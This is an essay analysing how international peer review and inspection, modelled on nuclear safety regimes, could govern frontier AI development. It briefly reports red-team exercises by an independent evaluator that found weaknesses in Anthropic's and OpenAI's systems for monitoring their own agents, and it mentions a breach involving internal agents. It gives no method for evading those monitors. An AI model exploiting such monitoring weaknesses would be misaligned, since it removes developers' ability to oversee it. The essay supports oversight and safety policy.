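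The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a failure in one state does not change the chance of a failure in another. That is doubtful for AI, because companies use similar methods and could share the same flaw. If failures tended to happen together, fewer years would have any failure, but a bad year could be much worse. In the extreme case, the careful states would fail only in years when the weak one did too. The yearly chance of at least one failure would then be 10 per cent, and halving the careful states' risk would not reduce it.

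Voluntary review probably would not reach states that are weak on safety. METR examined Anthropic and OpenAI with their cooperation, but a company that neglects safety has less reason to agree to an evaluation. The same is true of governments; Japan, for example, did not ask for a follow-up mission.

Several countries with ageing Soviet-designed reactors lacked money and expertise and welcomed foreign reviewers because they hoped for help with both. Other countries that supervise an industry badly for the same reason may also volunteer for review. But the states that host frontier AI developers are mostly rich. If one of them supervises its companies badly, it is more likely to have chosen to, perhaps because it wants them to move faster, and offers of advice won't change that choice.

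A treaty that obliged every host state to report would at least expose a weak one to questions from the others. All 37 parties with nuclear plants reported and attended the review meeting in 2026, so a binding duty with no penalty can get countries that have joined to take part, but it can't make a country join.

### Peer review among companies

Companies could review one another without waiting for a treaty. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied how companies in aviation and nuclear power had done this. They drew four lessons from each industry, using official documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both, and that similar groups could make good use of AI companies' expertise. Two of their recommendations are for national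 regulators, but most are for such groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies formed.

Nuclear operators have had two such bodies. WANO reviews plants worldwide and keeps the results confidential. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the American system an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the operators' mutual insurer also uses INPO's findings to set their premiums. The federal regulator is a further check, and INPO once brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by giving the regulator damaging information.

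The American example is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that peer pressure works on its own. AI companies have no mutual insurer that charges them more after a bad review, and the United States has no federal AI regulator that a reviewer could take its concerns to.

AI companies also compete more directly than American nuclear utilities did when INPO began. Most of those utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer who visited another company's plant was not collecting information for a competitor. A Google employee who reviewed Anthropic's training methods might use what they learned to help Google compete.

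An independent evaluator could avoid this problem. A METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones, which METR reported in March. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a researcher from Redwood Research, that also found new weaknesses. METR can therefore compare two competitors without either seeing the other's secrets. It can also warn one about a kind of problem it has noticed at the other, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

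But an evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Review among companies has a clear advantage over review among governments because it can cross borders without diplomacy. WANO sends foreign experts to Russian plants, and a similar body might one day send them to Chinese AI developers, though it would probably still need the Chinese government's permission. Company review would not improve the regulators, however, and a company that disliked the findings could leave unless its regulator, insurer or customers required membership.

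### Four possible designs

Governments could build an AI treaty around peer review in several ways, or use inspection instead.

| Design | What foreigners would see | If they found a serious weakness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and meetings only | A government's own account | Questions and a repeated finding | The government may not know what its companies are doing |
| Compulsory on-site review of regulators | The regulator's staff, files and inspections | A detailed report and a follow-up visit | Too few regulators and reviewers |
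| Binding rules with peer review | Evidence that a country follows each rule | A finding of breach, possibly with a penalty | Agreeing on rules and keeping them up to date |
| Inspection with power to stop development | Companies' records, computers and staff | An order to stop | Rivals must admit each other's inspectors |

A review system limited to reports and meetings, as under the Convention, would be the easiest kind for the United States and China to accept. It would have given Australia the right to ask American officials how they supervised OpenAI's internal agents. But the officials might have known little, because no federal law required OpenAI to report the breach to them.

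The case for such a weak treaty is that the least careful state might join it. In the five-state example, suppose a strict treaty halved the risk in the four careful states but the fifth refused to join. A lenient treaty could reduce the overall risk by as much if it lowered the fifth state's risk from 10 per cent to about 8.2 per cent and changed nothing in the others. Even this seemingly modest reduction is uncertain, because the nuclear record contains no clear case in which the meetings alone made a reluctant government do something expensive.

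**On-site review of AI regulators would be compulsory.** Foreign experts would visit each regulator on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and return to check what it had done about their findings. Nobody made that return visit in Japan after the 2007 review. The European Union already requires its members to invite reviews of their nuclear regulators, though less often.

The reviewers could watch the regulator's inspectors at work and ask to see how they had handled a particular incident, without needing to enter a company or see how it trains a model. This approach fits the limits on disclosure better than a direct review of companies would. It could also expose a regulator that simply accepts what companies tell it, though a short visit might miss that, as happened in Japan. The United States, China and India all rejected compulsory missions for nuclear power in 2011 and would probably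 find them harder to accept for AI.

Under binding rules with peer review, countries would agree on specific duties, and reviewers would check whether each country met them. The rules could require a government to warn an affected country within days of learning about an incident, to see full versions of outside evaluations, and to supervise models that companies use internally. They would not have to define a safe model. A reviewer could establish fairly objectively whether a country had broken such a rule, which is very difficult under the Convention's requirement to take "appropriate steps".

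Rules can go out of date, and the failed Swiss amendment shows how hard it is to change a treaty. With AI advancing at the pace METR measured, the negotiators would have to put technical details in standards that the parties could revise without a new round of ratifications. A larger problem is that the state that most needed the rules might stay out, while careful states could accept them easily because they already planned to follow them. Trade restrictions like those Trager and colleagues propose could persuade that state to join, but a country under threat of losing access to chips would also be less candid with its reviewers.

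AI Frontiers gives the most concrete recent account of how inspection with power to stop development might work. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter the buildings, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this, so the inspectors would need few new tools. Governments could use the findings to enforce limits on training or on AI that conducts AI research by itself.

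Inspectors of this kind would see far more than a Country Group would, including things that counting chips would not reveal. METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, so an agency that tracked only computing power would have seen little sign of it.

AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Judging AI research would be harder. The agreement allowed safety work but not attempts to make the model more capable, and an inspector might have to decide which of these an experiment was, even though the same experiment can be both. The two governments would also have to decide who could order a company to stop when their inspectors disagreed.

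Inspection by the two largest hosts would leave out a weak third state, unless they pressed it to join or denied it chips. It would also last only as long as both hosts wanted it. If one shut the inspectors out, AI Frontiers suggests that the other could still slow its rival's AI development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Sabotage and cyberattacks could start the kind of conflict that a joint slowdown is meant to prevent.
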